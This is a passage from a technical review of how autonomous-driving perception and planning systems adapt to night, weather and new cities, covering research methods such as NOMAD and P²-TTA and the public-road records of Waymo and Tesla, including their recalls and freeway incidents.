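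On ACDC's separate test images, which mix all four conditions, the best scores are close together. Shapiro and colleagues' method reaches 78.6. They list 78.8 for SoMA, another 2025 method that starts from a foundation model, compared with about 70 for MIC. Rein and VLTSeg, which use no target images, reach 77.6 and 77.9. One-point differences between methods with different pretraining and source data are weak evidence about adaptation.

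#### Does adaptation still add anything?

*Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did find that adaptation and foundation models help each other. It put a foundation model into an adaptation method. At the same network size, the combination beat the best previous method by 1.2 points on the target and by 6.1 on conditions outside the training data. Both networks were adapted, so the comparison does not show what adaptation itself contributed.

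The 2025 study by Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman measured the benefit of adaptation by training the same foundation-model network with and without unlabelled target images. When the labelled source data was computer-generated street scenes, adaptation added 8 points with a weaker dataset but only 2 with a stronger, more varied one. When the source was a diverse set of real images, adaptation added nothing.

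The 2-point figure is weak evidence about performance in darkness, because the test images for the generated source data came from Cityscapes and are mostly daytime. DINOv2, the foundation model in that study, had also already had some help with the target before any adaptation, because its makers used Cityscapes to choose similar web images for its training. Schwonberg and colleagues avoided DINOv2 for this reason.

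A few labels may help more than a lot of unlabelled video. Englert and colleagues (2025) adapted a network from generated images, then added one sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels, about 186 images. It scored 85 points, the same as a network trained on all the labels. If each night image took 3.3 hours to label, as ACDC's did, labelling 186 would take about 600 hours. A company could afford that for each new condition, though nobody has shown that the same fraction is enough at night.

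### Changing the sensor instead of the model

A developer can also try to reduce the domain shift by using a sensor whose readings change less at night. One candidate is an event camera. Each of its pixels reports when its brightness has changed by a certain proportion, rather than the brightness itself, so a moving edge produces a similar signal under sunlight and under a street lamp.

Sevinc, Wu and Cruz (2025), in *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras*, tested the idea on DDD20, a set of drives recorded with a sensor that captures events and greyscale frames at once. They used about 130,000 matched frames from the day and as many from the night, summing the events over each 50 milliseconds to form an image. The task was to predict the driver's steering angle rather than detect objects. The average greyscale pixel value fell from 160 by day to 14 at night, on a scale of 0 to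 255, while the average event pixel value fell only from 112 to 104.

Errors are in degrees of steering wheel angle. In the mostly-day and mostly-night training sets, roughly one frame in five comes from the other condition.

| Training data | Event camera, night test | Greyscale, night test | Event camera, day test | Greyscale, day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 20.8 | 21.4 | 11.8 | 16.3 |
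| Mostly day | 11.8 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Mostly night | 8.1 | 12.6 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Night only | 7.1 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

When the training data was mostly daytime with some night frames, the event camera's error at night was about a third lower than the greyscale camera's. With no night data, neither camera's network learned anything useful about night driving. They did no better than always predicting the average steering angle, which would give an error of about 21 degrees on either test. A small shift in pixel statistics between day and night was evidently not enough for zero-shot transfer.

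Both sensors' scores are a little too high because Sevinc and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the test frames, which are the last 15% of the same recordings that supplied the training data. The greyscale images were nearly black at night, so a modern car camera with a longer exposure would probably do better. They do not claim that event cameras close the gap, and suggest adding one to a car's other sensors.

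### Why published scores are hard to compare

Neither survey shows which method is best. Liu and colleagues sort about 150 papers by technique and by whether the target data has labels, and they explain how each technique works and how it fails, but they give no scores on a common test. They conclude that unsupervised methods still perform worse than supervised ones, which is consistent with the ACDC results above, though the gap has shrunk since 2023.

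Alam and colleagues review 30 methods for translating images between day and night and find a mismatch between what researchers measure and what driving requires. Many papers report how realistic the images look, often with a statistic that compares whole collections of real and generated images. A method can score well on realism and still delete a distant pedestrian or bend a lane line. Alam and colleagues recommend testing a perception network on real night images and checking that video stays stable from frame to frame.

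They also checked in December 2025 what was publicly available for 34 methods. Code was available for 29, trained weights for 22, and everything needed to repeat the experiments for 19. They did not run any of it, so other researchers may be able to reproduce the results of fewer than 19.

Even when a comparison is fair, the ranking of methods on one shift may not hold on another. In Schwonberg and colleagues' tests, MIC on MiT-B5 beat DACS on EVA02-L by 5.6 points in adapting from a video game to Cityscapes, but DACS on EVA02-L led by 5.0 points in adapting from clear to bad weather on ACDC. Adaptation researchers have long used the video-game test as a standard, so a developer who relied on it could have chosen the weaker method for bad weather.

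### What adaptation costs by day

A model adapted to night driving must still work in daylight. Liu and colleagues warn that a network can forget its source domain when trained further on the target, but they give no figures, and most adaptation papers don't measure the effect. Wu and colleagues write that UniDA3D stays competitive in clear weather but publish no clear-weather scores. Schwonberg and colleagues did test their adapted networks on Cityscapes, where DAFormer on EVA02-L scored 3.5 points below DACS, but they give no unadapted score, so we can't tell whether adaptation reduced either network's accuracy there.

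The direct measurements are mildly reassuring about performance in clear weather and by day. In Shapiro and colleagues' experiments, clear-weather mIoU rose from 78.6 to 81.7 with the final mixture of edited and generated images and to 78.8 with real labelled images of all conditions, but fell to 78.2 with edited images. In the steering experiment, adding some night frames to the daytime ones changed the daytime error by less than 0.2 degrees for either camera.

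All of these networks kept their labelled daytime data during the further training. Daytime accuracy fell when night data largely replaced it. The event-camera network trained mostly on night frames had a daytime error of 17.3 degrees, against 11.6 for the one trained mostly on day frames and 22.1 for the one trained on no day frames. Averaged-teacher methods also keep the daytime labels in every batch, which should protect daytime accuracy. Reporting scores on ACDC's clear images alongside the others would check this with almost no extra work.

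## Experiments on adapting the driving policy

In a new domain, a driving policy can locate every car and kerb and still choose the wrong lane or speed, because the right action also depends on traffic rules, local customs, road layouts and tyre grip. PlanT, which receives exact object positions, failed in this way in the Fail2Drive tests.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* measures this kind of loss for a change of city. Its policies receive the true positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges instead of camera images, and must reach a goal point within a nine-second simulated scene. A policy trained to copy Boston drivers succeeded in 55.8% of Boston scenes but only 42.3% of Singapore scenes. The Singapore scenes were no harder, since a policy trained to copy Singapore drivers succeeded in 55.5% of them. Perception errors can't explain the loss, because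 the Boston policy received true positions in both cities.

Driving side explains little of the Boston policy's poor performance in Singapore. When the team flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rate rose only to 44.0%. Narrower lanes and different junctions probably matter more, as most of the policy's failures involved leaving the road. However, the test may understate the effect of driving side, because a typical scene has three vehicles, about half of them standing still, so a car on the wrong side seldom meets another.

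Most traffic signs have equivalents abroad. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) took 34 signs from Russian traffic rules, which follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on road signs, and looked for signs or markings with the same meaning in other countries. Countries that have signed the convention had equivalents for 92% of the signs on average. A policy's knowledge of signs should therefore mostly carry over if its perception can recognise the local designs. The comparison did not cover unwritten customs, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists driving habits, along with signs and rules, as frequent causes of bad plans in new places.

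### Early work: reusing weights and labels

The simplest way to transfer a policy is to keep part of a trained network and retrain the rest. The early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, which most tasks share, while later layers are more specialised. A developer can freeze the early layers, keeping their weights fixed, and train only the later ones on the new data. Training fewer weights takes less data, but the frozen layers can't learn new low-level features, which is a problem if the target images differ too much from the original ones.

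In *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning Based self-driving Car Using Transfer Learning*, Sumanth, Punn and colleagues (2020) adapted VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, to predict steering. They froze four of its five convolutional blocks and retrained the last on 45,400 dashboard images from California. Its typical steering error was about 4.9 degrees, compared with 5.4 for NVIDIA's smaller steering network, and it needed 40 passes through the data instead of 100. This is weak evidence for freezing, because VGG16 had about 40 times as many trainable weights as the NVIDIA network even with four blocks frozen. The experiment also doesn't test transfer between driving conditions, since the source was ordinary photographs and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

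Khan, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions*, did transfer steering between weathers, using a teacher and a student network in CARLA:

1. Train the teacher on 3,200 sunny images with recorded steering angles.
2. Use a translation network to redraw sunny images in ten other weathers.
3. Show the teacher the sunny original and the student the redrawn version.
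4. Train the student to give the teacher's answer, or the recorded angle where one exists.

The teacher therefore labels only images like those it was trained on, whereas in self-training a network labels target images, which it may misinterpret.

The models were tested on turns in a different town, in 15 weathers. On average, the teacher stayed in its lane 59.3% of the time and the student 83.8%. A network trained with true steering labels for every weather and for the test town did so 98.0% of the time. In one weather the student raised the teacher's 32.5% to 90.4%, but in another it did slightly worse than the teacher. The method assumes that the right steering angle is the same in all weather, which is reasonable here because the car drove with a fixed throttle, but it could not teach a policy to slow down in the rain.

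Later work also transferred what networks had learned about motion. *Improving Generalization of Transfer Learning Across Domains Using Spatio-Temporal Features* (Akhauri, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) trained a network with a memory of earlier frames in one CARLA town, then used its weights as the starting point for training in a second. The main task was to classify 15-image sequences as safe or ending in a collision. On YouTube crash videos, which were not used in training, the network was right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier transfer method. That method had no memory, so the gain may come more from the memory than from the transferred weights.

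### NOMAD: practising on a map of the new city

The 2026 paper on new cities goes further by adapting a policy without any human driving data from the target city. Its method, NOMAD, assumes that a city's map largely determines how to drive there. The developer supplies a lane-level map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. In the experiments, the team took density from nuPlan recordings and, because the map had no posted limits, used the highest starting speed in each recorded scene instead. NOMAD therefore used some statistics from recorded traffic, but no recorded paths.

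The training loop has six steps:

1. Train a policy to copy human drivers in the source city, using 3,200 scenes of nine seconds each, or eight hours in total.
2. Fill segments of the target map with vehicles at safe distances from one another. Give each moving vehicle a starting speed, on average 85% of the limit, and a goal about nine seconds' drive ahead.
3. Let copies of the policy drive all the moving vehicles at once, which researchers call self-play. Ten times a second, each copy chooses a small change in position and heading.
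4. Give each vehicle a reward of 1 for coming within 2 m of its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions that earned more than expected, with a further penalty for departing from the source policy.
6. Repeat for a billion steps, which takes 72 hours of GPU time, and save versions along the way.

The penalty in step 5 preserves human habits, which the reward ignores. It is 0.08 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

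D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the source policy's probability of choosing action a, q(a) is the adapted policy's, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the Boston policy would move right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. If the adapted policy moves right with probability 0.1, D is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3) = 1.03. If it moves right with probability 0.01, D is 2.62. Abandoning a habit completely is therefore expensive, and the policy does it only where the rewards in the new city justify it.

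#### Gains over zero-shot transfer

The team tested the policies on 800 recorded Singapore scenes held out from training. Realism, scored from 0 to 1, measures how closely a policy's speeds, distances from other vehicles and position on the road match those of local human drivers.

| Policy in Singapore | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Copied Boston drivers (zero-shot) | 42.3% | 0.680 |
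| Copied Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, best saved versions | 87.3% to 94.3% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded human paths, replayed | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The replayed human paths miss some goals only because the policy's fixed set of movements can't reproduce them exactly.

Among NOMAD's best versions, those with higher success are slightly less realistic. The most successful version scores 7 points higher on success than the most realistic one and about 0.012 lower on realism. A developer without local drives can't measure realism, but can choose the most successful version and lose little of it. A stronger penalty for leaving the source policy shifts the balance towards realism.

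NOMAD also worked in the other direction, from Singapore to the US cities. In Boston, success rose from 36.7% to between 72% and 89%, depending on the version. In Pittsburgh, the best versions reached 80% to 86%, also far above the unadapted policy. The Boston results varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 9 points. Gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right in both, were similar in size, so NOMAD does more than teach the policy to drive on the other side of the road.

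Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. In the move from Boston to Singapore, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%. Failures involving leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of scenes, and those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. A vehicle that hits something can continue and counts as successful if it reaches its goal, so these figures leave out some collisions, which the realism score does include.

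Practising on Boston streets instead of Singapore's helped only a little in Singapore, so the target map is essential to the method's gain. Self-play without a human-trained starting policy reached its goals 99% of the time but scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on realism. Adding 3,200 Singapore scenes with human drives improved on NOMAD only modestly. The comparison lacks the most obvious baseline, a Boston policy trained further on the same Singapore drives.

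#### Limits of the simulated practice

Policies trained against copies of themselves can come to depend on one another's quirks. As a check for this, pairing policies from separate training runs hardly changed the success rate. The rate fell when the other cars replayed recorded human paths and could not react, but it stayed well above that of the unadapted policy.

The practice scenes were unrealistic. A classifier could distinguish them from recorded scenes almost perfectly, partly because the nearest vehicle was typically 124 m away, compared with 27 m in the recordings. The training worked anyway, which is encouraging, but the policy was overcautious around rows of parked cars because the map has no kerbside parking and so gave it too little practice with them. The practice traffic consisted only of vehicles, and the simulator ignores tyre grip, so the results provide little evidence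 about pedestrians or winter.

NOMAD trained its policy on the same Singapore streets used in the test. This is fair, because a developer would have the map, but the experiment doesn't show how well the policy drives where the map is out of date. The method would fit most easily into a modular system, whose planner already receives a list of objects. An end-to-end model would need realistic images of the new city to train on.

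### Updating a model while it drives

Test-time adaptation needs no preparation for the target, because the model learns from unlabelled data while in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduced such a method, P²-TTA, in November 2026. It changes only the scale and shift values in selected normalization layers, which keep a network's internal signals within a standard range. If fog weakens all the signals in a layer, a new scale could partly correct that without altering what the rest of the network has learned. For UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, this means updating about 30,000 of 132 million weights, or 0.02%. (The paper gives an average of 0.11% over six models, but its own counts work out to about 0.01%.)

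P²-TTA learns from two signals:

- **Uncertainty in perception.** For a detection with confidence q, the uncertainty is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is 0.67 at a confidence of 60% and 0.20 at 95%. Reducing it makes the model commit to an answer, though not necessarily the right one.
- **Hindsight about the plan.** The model's plan from the previous frame predicted where the car would be now. The error is the squared distance between that prediction and the car's measured position.

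On each frame, the method takes these steps:

1. Adjust the selected weights to reduce the sum of the two signals.
2. Limit each new weight to within 0.005 of a running average of its past values.
3. Run the previous frame through the model again. If the predicted position is not closer to the measured one than before, undo the change.
4. Update the running average, giving 20% weight to the current values.

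This took 20 ms per frame on average, but on a data-centre processor that may be faster than a car's computer.

#### Artificial fog, snow and brightness

The team simulated the weather in these tests by applying filters to nuScenes images. The first four rows below use the highest of five settings. The last row comes from a test at the third setting that blurred the images and added errors to the car's measured position and heading. The brightness filter lightens an image, so none of the rows tests darkness. Recovery is the share of the performance loss that adaptation reversed. For example, camera noise raised UniAD's average distance from the human's path from 0.94 m to 1.38 m, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25 m, a recovery of about 30%.

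| Disturbance | Recovery in planning error | Recovery in planned collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Camera noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Position and heading errors with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Each figure averages the recovery rates of six models without weighting them by the size of the loss. Fog added 2.5 m to ST-P3's error, and adaptation recovered 80% of that increase. Fog added only about 1 cm to CoIRL-AD's error, and adaptation recovered 91% of it. The fog average therefore makes adaptation look more useful than it was for most of the models. The filters left the roads dry and the traffic unchanged, so the tests did not show whether the plans suited slippery roads.

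Gains were smaller on NAVSIM, where the method can make only one update per scene. PDMS recovered by 9.3% on average under camera noise. DiffusionDrive's score, for example, fell from 88.0 to 78.1 and recovered to 78.9.

#### From Boston to Singapore

The change of city was real. The team let the Boston-trained SparseDrive described earlier adapt in the same three Singapore districts.

| District | Planning error before | After | Planned collisions before | After |
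|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Both measures improved in every district, but the errors stayed well above the 0.61 m in Boston. The method recovered between 10% and 36% of the difference. Those percentages are rough, because the Boston scenes are different and the model may have memorized some of the streets.

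The hindsight signal is also more informative in this test than it would be in a self-driving car. In a recording, the measured position is where a human drove, so each update moves the model slightly towards how a Singapore driver drove. When the model controls the car, the measured position mostly results from its own plan. If it planned to drift over the centre line and did so, the prediction would match the position and the signal would show no error.

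The method still helped in closed-loop tests, which avoid this problem. On Bench2Drive with camera noise, it raised the driving scores of all five models by 4 to 9 points. But the test had only ten routes, and when the team tried several settings for a model, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation.

#### What an update on the road could break

An update can improve one part of driving and worsen another. When UniAD learned from hindsight alone, its planning error recovered by 20%, but its planned collisions rose by 6% of the original loss. Step 3 checks only the car's position, so it would not prevent this.

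A faulty sensor can also cause the model to learn the wrong behavior. With typical errors of 2 m in position and 5 degrees in heading, adaptation recovered only 4% of the planning error, and with errors twice as large it recovered none.

Weights could also drift on a long drive, because step 2 limits their distance from a running average that itself moves. Each update can move that average by up to 0.001, so at two frames a second a weight could in theory move by 0.12 in a minute and about 7 in an hour. The tests on nuScenes reset the weights after every scene of about 20 seconds, so they could not show whether this happens. On clean images, adaptation reduced planning error by 1.9% on average.

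Adaptation also creates a problem for safety testing. A company tests one set of weights before release, but after an hour on the road each car would have a slightly different set. The team leaves for future work the question of when a car should start, pause and resume adapting.

Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, adapt the driving policy without changing its weights. They use in-context reinforcement learning, in which the network receives a record of its recent actions and their rewards as part of its input and adjusts its driving accordingly. They report safer and more comfortable driving in bad weather in CARLA than with earlier prompt-based methods. On a real road, the car would need a source of rewards, and it couldn't safely learn from collisions.

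### Supplying local rules as text

Traffic codes describe many of the differences in driving between countries. LLaDA, which Boyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to read the local code and correct plans that break it. The NOMAD paper argues that this works for explicit rules but not for behavior that no code describes, such as how to take a narrow bend.

More recent systems focus on finding the right rule. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) labels each legal provision with the conditions under which it applies, and retrieves it only if all of them are present in the scene. A rule labelled "urban road" and "rain" would be retrieved on a city street in the rain but not in dry weather. A language model then sorts the retrieved rules into what the car must do and what it must not do. This makes it possible to trace a decision back to the law, but retrieval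 depends on perception, so the system will miss the rule if it fails to detect the rain.

*DriveMCP* (2026) does something similar for driver assistance. It keeps separate rules for each jurisdiction and searches them both by exact words, which suits sign codes, and by meaning, which suits questions such as who has right of way at a roundabout. If the search fails, it gives the driver cautious advice and records the failure. A self-driving system would have to turn that caution into an action, such as slowing down.

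Two benchmarks test whether models can reason with local rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) compiles a 20-section handbook for each country on topics such as turning on red and pedestrian priority, partly from LLaDA's descriptions of regional traffic. *DriveCombo* (2026) names the country in every question, so it tests whether a model can apply the right rules but not whether it can identify the country. This simplification is reasonable because satellite positioning can provide that information.

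### How much local driving fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning on human drives from the target domain is the most direct method, but few figures show how much driving it takes. In the NOMAD experiments, a policy trained from scratch on eight hours of Singapore driving succeeded only 55.5% of the time. A policy that starts from Boston weights might need less driving, but the experiments included no such policy.

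*MVAdapt* (2026) used about 37,000 frames, or 3% of its full training data, to fine-tune a policy for a truck in CARLA. This experiment changed the vehicle rather than the location, but a new vehicle resembles a change in grip because the same command produces a different motion. For perception, ten labelled scenes recovered most of the performance a car detector lost between Germany and the United States, but that loss came mostly from differences in car size, which are much simpler to learn than driving customs. According to the survey of end-to-end training, developers have no clear criteria for choosing between fine-tuning and full retraining, and models often forget earlier skills when they adapt.

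*RoCA* is designed to make better use of the data a developer already has. It learns a set of typical scene descriptions and pairs each with a path from human driving. For a new scene, it predicts a path from the most similar descriptions using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the prediction's uncertainty. If only one description is stored and its similarity to the new scene is k, the uncertainty is 1 − k², ignoring noise, so it rises from 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 to 0.91 at a similarity of 0.3.

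RoCA fine-tunes the driving model on the human's path if the target drives include it, and otherwise uses its own predicted paths as pseudo-labels. The formula divides each planning error by the uncertainty, so unfamiliar scenes count for less, although the paper describes the opposite effect. Developers can also use the uncertainty to choose the most useful target drives to add to the training data. The paper reports better planning than with direct fine-tuning. But the pseudo-labels are based on paths that drivers took in the source city, so they probably can't teach a manoeuvre that those drivers never made.

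### What each method needs from the target

| Needed from the target | Method | What it changes | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Zero-shot use of the source policy | Nothing | The baseline in most of these experiments |
| Traffic code | LLaDA and its successors | The plan, or advice to the driver | Mostly reasoning about rules |
| Lane map, speed limits, traffic density | NOMAD | The whole policy, before deployment | Simulated traffic, perfect perception |
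| Unlabelled images | Khan and colleagues | A new student network | Turns in CARLA, steering only |
| Live video and the car's position | P²-TTA | About 0.01% of the weights, during the drive | Filtered recordings, Singapore drives, ten CARLA routes |
| Rewards during the drive | Khurram and colleagues | The network's input | Bad weather in CARLA |
| Human drives | Fine-tuning, *RoCA* | Part or all of the model | Recordings and CARLA |

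The cheaper inputs each leave something out. A map shows where the lanes go but not how local drivers merge, and a traffic code gives the written rules but not the customs. Unlabelled images show what rain looks like but not how much to slow down. Human drives include all of this information, but only for the conditions in which someone drove, so a policy trained on a summer's data from a new city would not learn to drive there on snow.

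The results can't be used to rank the methods, because NOMAD's success rates come from simulated scenes with perfect perception, while P²-TTA's errors are distances from a human driver's recorded path. A fair comparison would adapt the same Boston policy to Singapore with each method and test every version in closed loop on the same streets. Including policies fine-tuned on one, ten and a hundred hours of local driving would also show how much human driving data gives the same improvement as a map.

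## The record of systems on public roads

Driving systems on public roads face real darkness, rain and unfamiliar streets, and their own mistakes affect what happens next. No experiment tests them this way on the same scale. However, the companies behind them publish little about how well they drive in each condition. Most of the public evidence comes from company statements, permits, recall filings and crash reports, and it covers only the places and times in which a company or driver chose to use the system.

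### Preparing for snow

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The company described how it prepares for a new kind of weather in a blog post, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). By then, it said, its system could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. The work on snow had four stages:

1. **Collecting data.** Waymo drove tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, and trained its models on the recordings.
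2. **Extending the system.** Engineers added models that tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart. When the car detects poor grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.
3. **Testing.** Waymo provoked extreme situations on closed courses, such as losing traction on ice. It used simulation for rare events, such as the snowfall in New Orleans the previous winter.
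4. **Restricting.** Once a service opens, local conditions determine when the cars may run.

The second stage helps with black ice, which a camera-only system can mistake for a wet road. Waymo's cars also respond to what they sense through the road and to how other drivers behave, and each car shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in its city. A car could receive readings about an icy bridge from one that crossed it earlier, which none of the policies in the adaptation experiments could do.

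A company can also collect far more local driving than those experiments used. Driving 50,000 miles at 25 mph would take 2,000 hours, whereas NOMAD's source policy learned from eight hours of human driving. The snow miles were still less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles Waymo had covered by then.

Waymo describes its product as one system that can drive in both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. This is a claim of transfer, but not zero-shot transfer, because the system had trained on snow before any winter service in Denver. Success in Denver would show that snow driving learned in Michigan and the Sierra carries over to another snowy place. Waymo's post gives no measurements of the system's snow driving before and after the training, so readers can't tell how much the extra data helped, or whether the new models or the restrictions helped more.

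### Opening new cities and roads

Waymo has expanded one permitted set of conditions at a time. Its first California permit for testing without a safety driver, in 2018, covered city streets, rural roads and highways with limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Waymo said then that its cars could handle fog and light rain. CBS News reported that until November 21, 2025, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then approved a much larger area, but Waymo gave no date for starting service in the new parts.

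Waymo also phases in each launch. It opened in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa during 2026 and carried hundreds of thousands of riders there before letting anyone with the app book a ride on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025) reports that driverless freeway rides, which began in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, were also initially limited to selected riders.

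These launches are good evidence that a company can extend one driving system to many cities, but weak evidence about how well a trained model transfers, for three reasons. Waymo chose the cities, and snow is rare in all three of the 2026 cities named here. The cars rely on maps, so the system has detailed information about a city before it carries passengers there. Waymo was also changing its vehicles and sensors during the same period. A Waymo filing with California's Public Utilities Commission refers to a newly approved vehicle, the Ojai, and the recalls described below cover two generations of the driving system. If the cars did better in Tampa than they had in Phoenix at the same stage, the cause could be the sensors, the software or the city.

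### Tesla's claim to drive almost anywhere

Tesla doesn't open its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, city by city. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. The current investigation of FSD by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026), more than 800 times the number in Waymo's largest recall.

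Tesla has also made broad claims about light and weather. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has since questioned Tesla on 15 marketing claims by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD can drive in a blizzard, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek.

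The wide use of FSD doesn't show that it works equally well in all these places, because the human driver corrects some of its mistakes and can switch it off in bad weather. When Tesla removed the human driver, it started with a few Cybercabs, cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. They began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and Tesla told the regulator it would add vehicles and places gradually, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The small start may reflect caution about driving in new places, but vehicle supply or regulation could also explain it.

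A petitioner alleged in September 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and sent three links to video footage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. It has not reached a finding. If the allegation is right, the cause might be a form of concept shift, since the correct speed on the same street changes when children are arriving at school. To drive at the correct speed, a model would need to detect the sign or flashing light, or be given the school's hours.

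### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers detected water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. TTNews placed the event in San Antonio, one of Waymo's new cities. According to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on higher-speed roads, and entering it can cause a loss of control. The recall covered all 3,791 systems then capable of driverless operation.

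This was a failure of planning more than perception, because the car noticed the water but chose the wrong response. PlanT failed in a similar way in the Fail2Drive tests. Camera images also don't show how deep muddy water is, so a shallow puddle and a dangerous flood can look alike but need different actions.

Waymo's immediate remedy was to avoid flooding rather than train its driving system to handle it. On the day of the event, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off higher-speed roads when flooding was likely. TTNews reported that it also suspended service in San Antonio for a time. When Waymo filed the recall on May 6, it was still working on a final remedy.

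On the morning of November 18, heavy rain flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, a city Waymo's cars had served for years. A Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another sat disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to the incident registry behind The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also describes several cars causing traffic jams. Waymo had put fewer cars on the road because of the forecast, but it still had to pause the whole service at about 11 a.m.

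Waymo paused service earlier for the next storm. On the evening of November 22, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that the company had agreed to pause ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. the next day, with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

The April car drove into water when it should have stopped, while the Oak Street car stopped when, judging from the press account, it could have driven around the water. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the second car misjudged the water or followed a cautious rule. Such a rule would probably be a good one, because a blocked lane is far less dangerous than a car in a flood. But a fleet that stops wherever it is unsure can obstruct a city during an emergency, so the company's safest option was to take the cars off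 the road.

These events also show why "rain" is too broad a label for a domain. Waymo's statement that its system handles rain may be accurate for most rainy days, but a few hours of flooding change which roads are passable, and ordinary wet-weather miles include very few examples of that. A system allowed to drive in rain can therefore face situations it has hardly ever encountered.

### Construction zones on freeways

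Waymo's move to freeways, a new type of road for its service, has gone less smoothly than its move to new cities. Waymo reported the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The account of the November events comes from Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), which relayed what the DMV told TechCrunch.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
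|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo limited freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 systems |
| June 16 to 29 | None reported | Waymo installed new software and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
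| By November 11 | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles | The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city |

Waymo gave two causes for the spring events. In some, the car didn't recognise the construction zone, which is a perception problem. In others, it gave too much priority to avoiding a different freeway hazard, which is a planning problem that better images of cones would not have fixed. The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities, made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone and improved its response to emergency vehicles. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

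The same kind of failure recurred within five months. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. This was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

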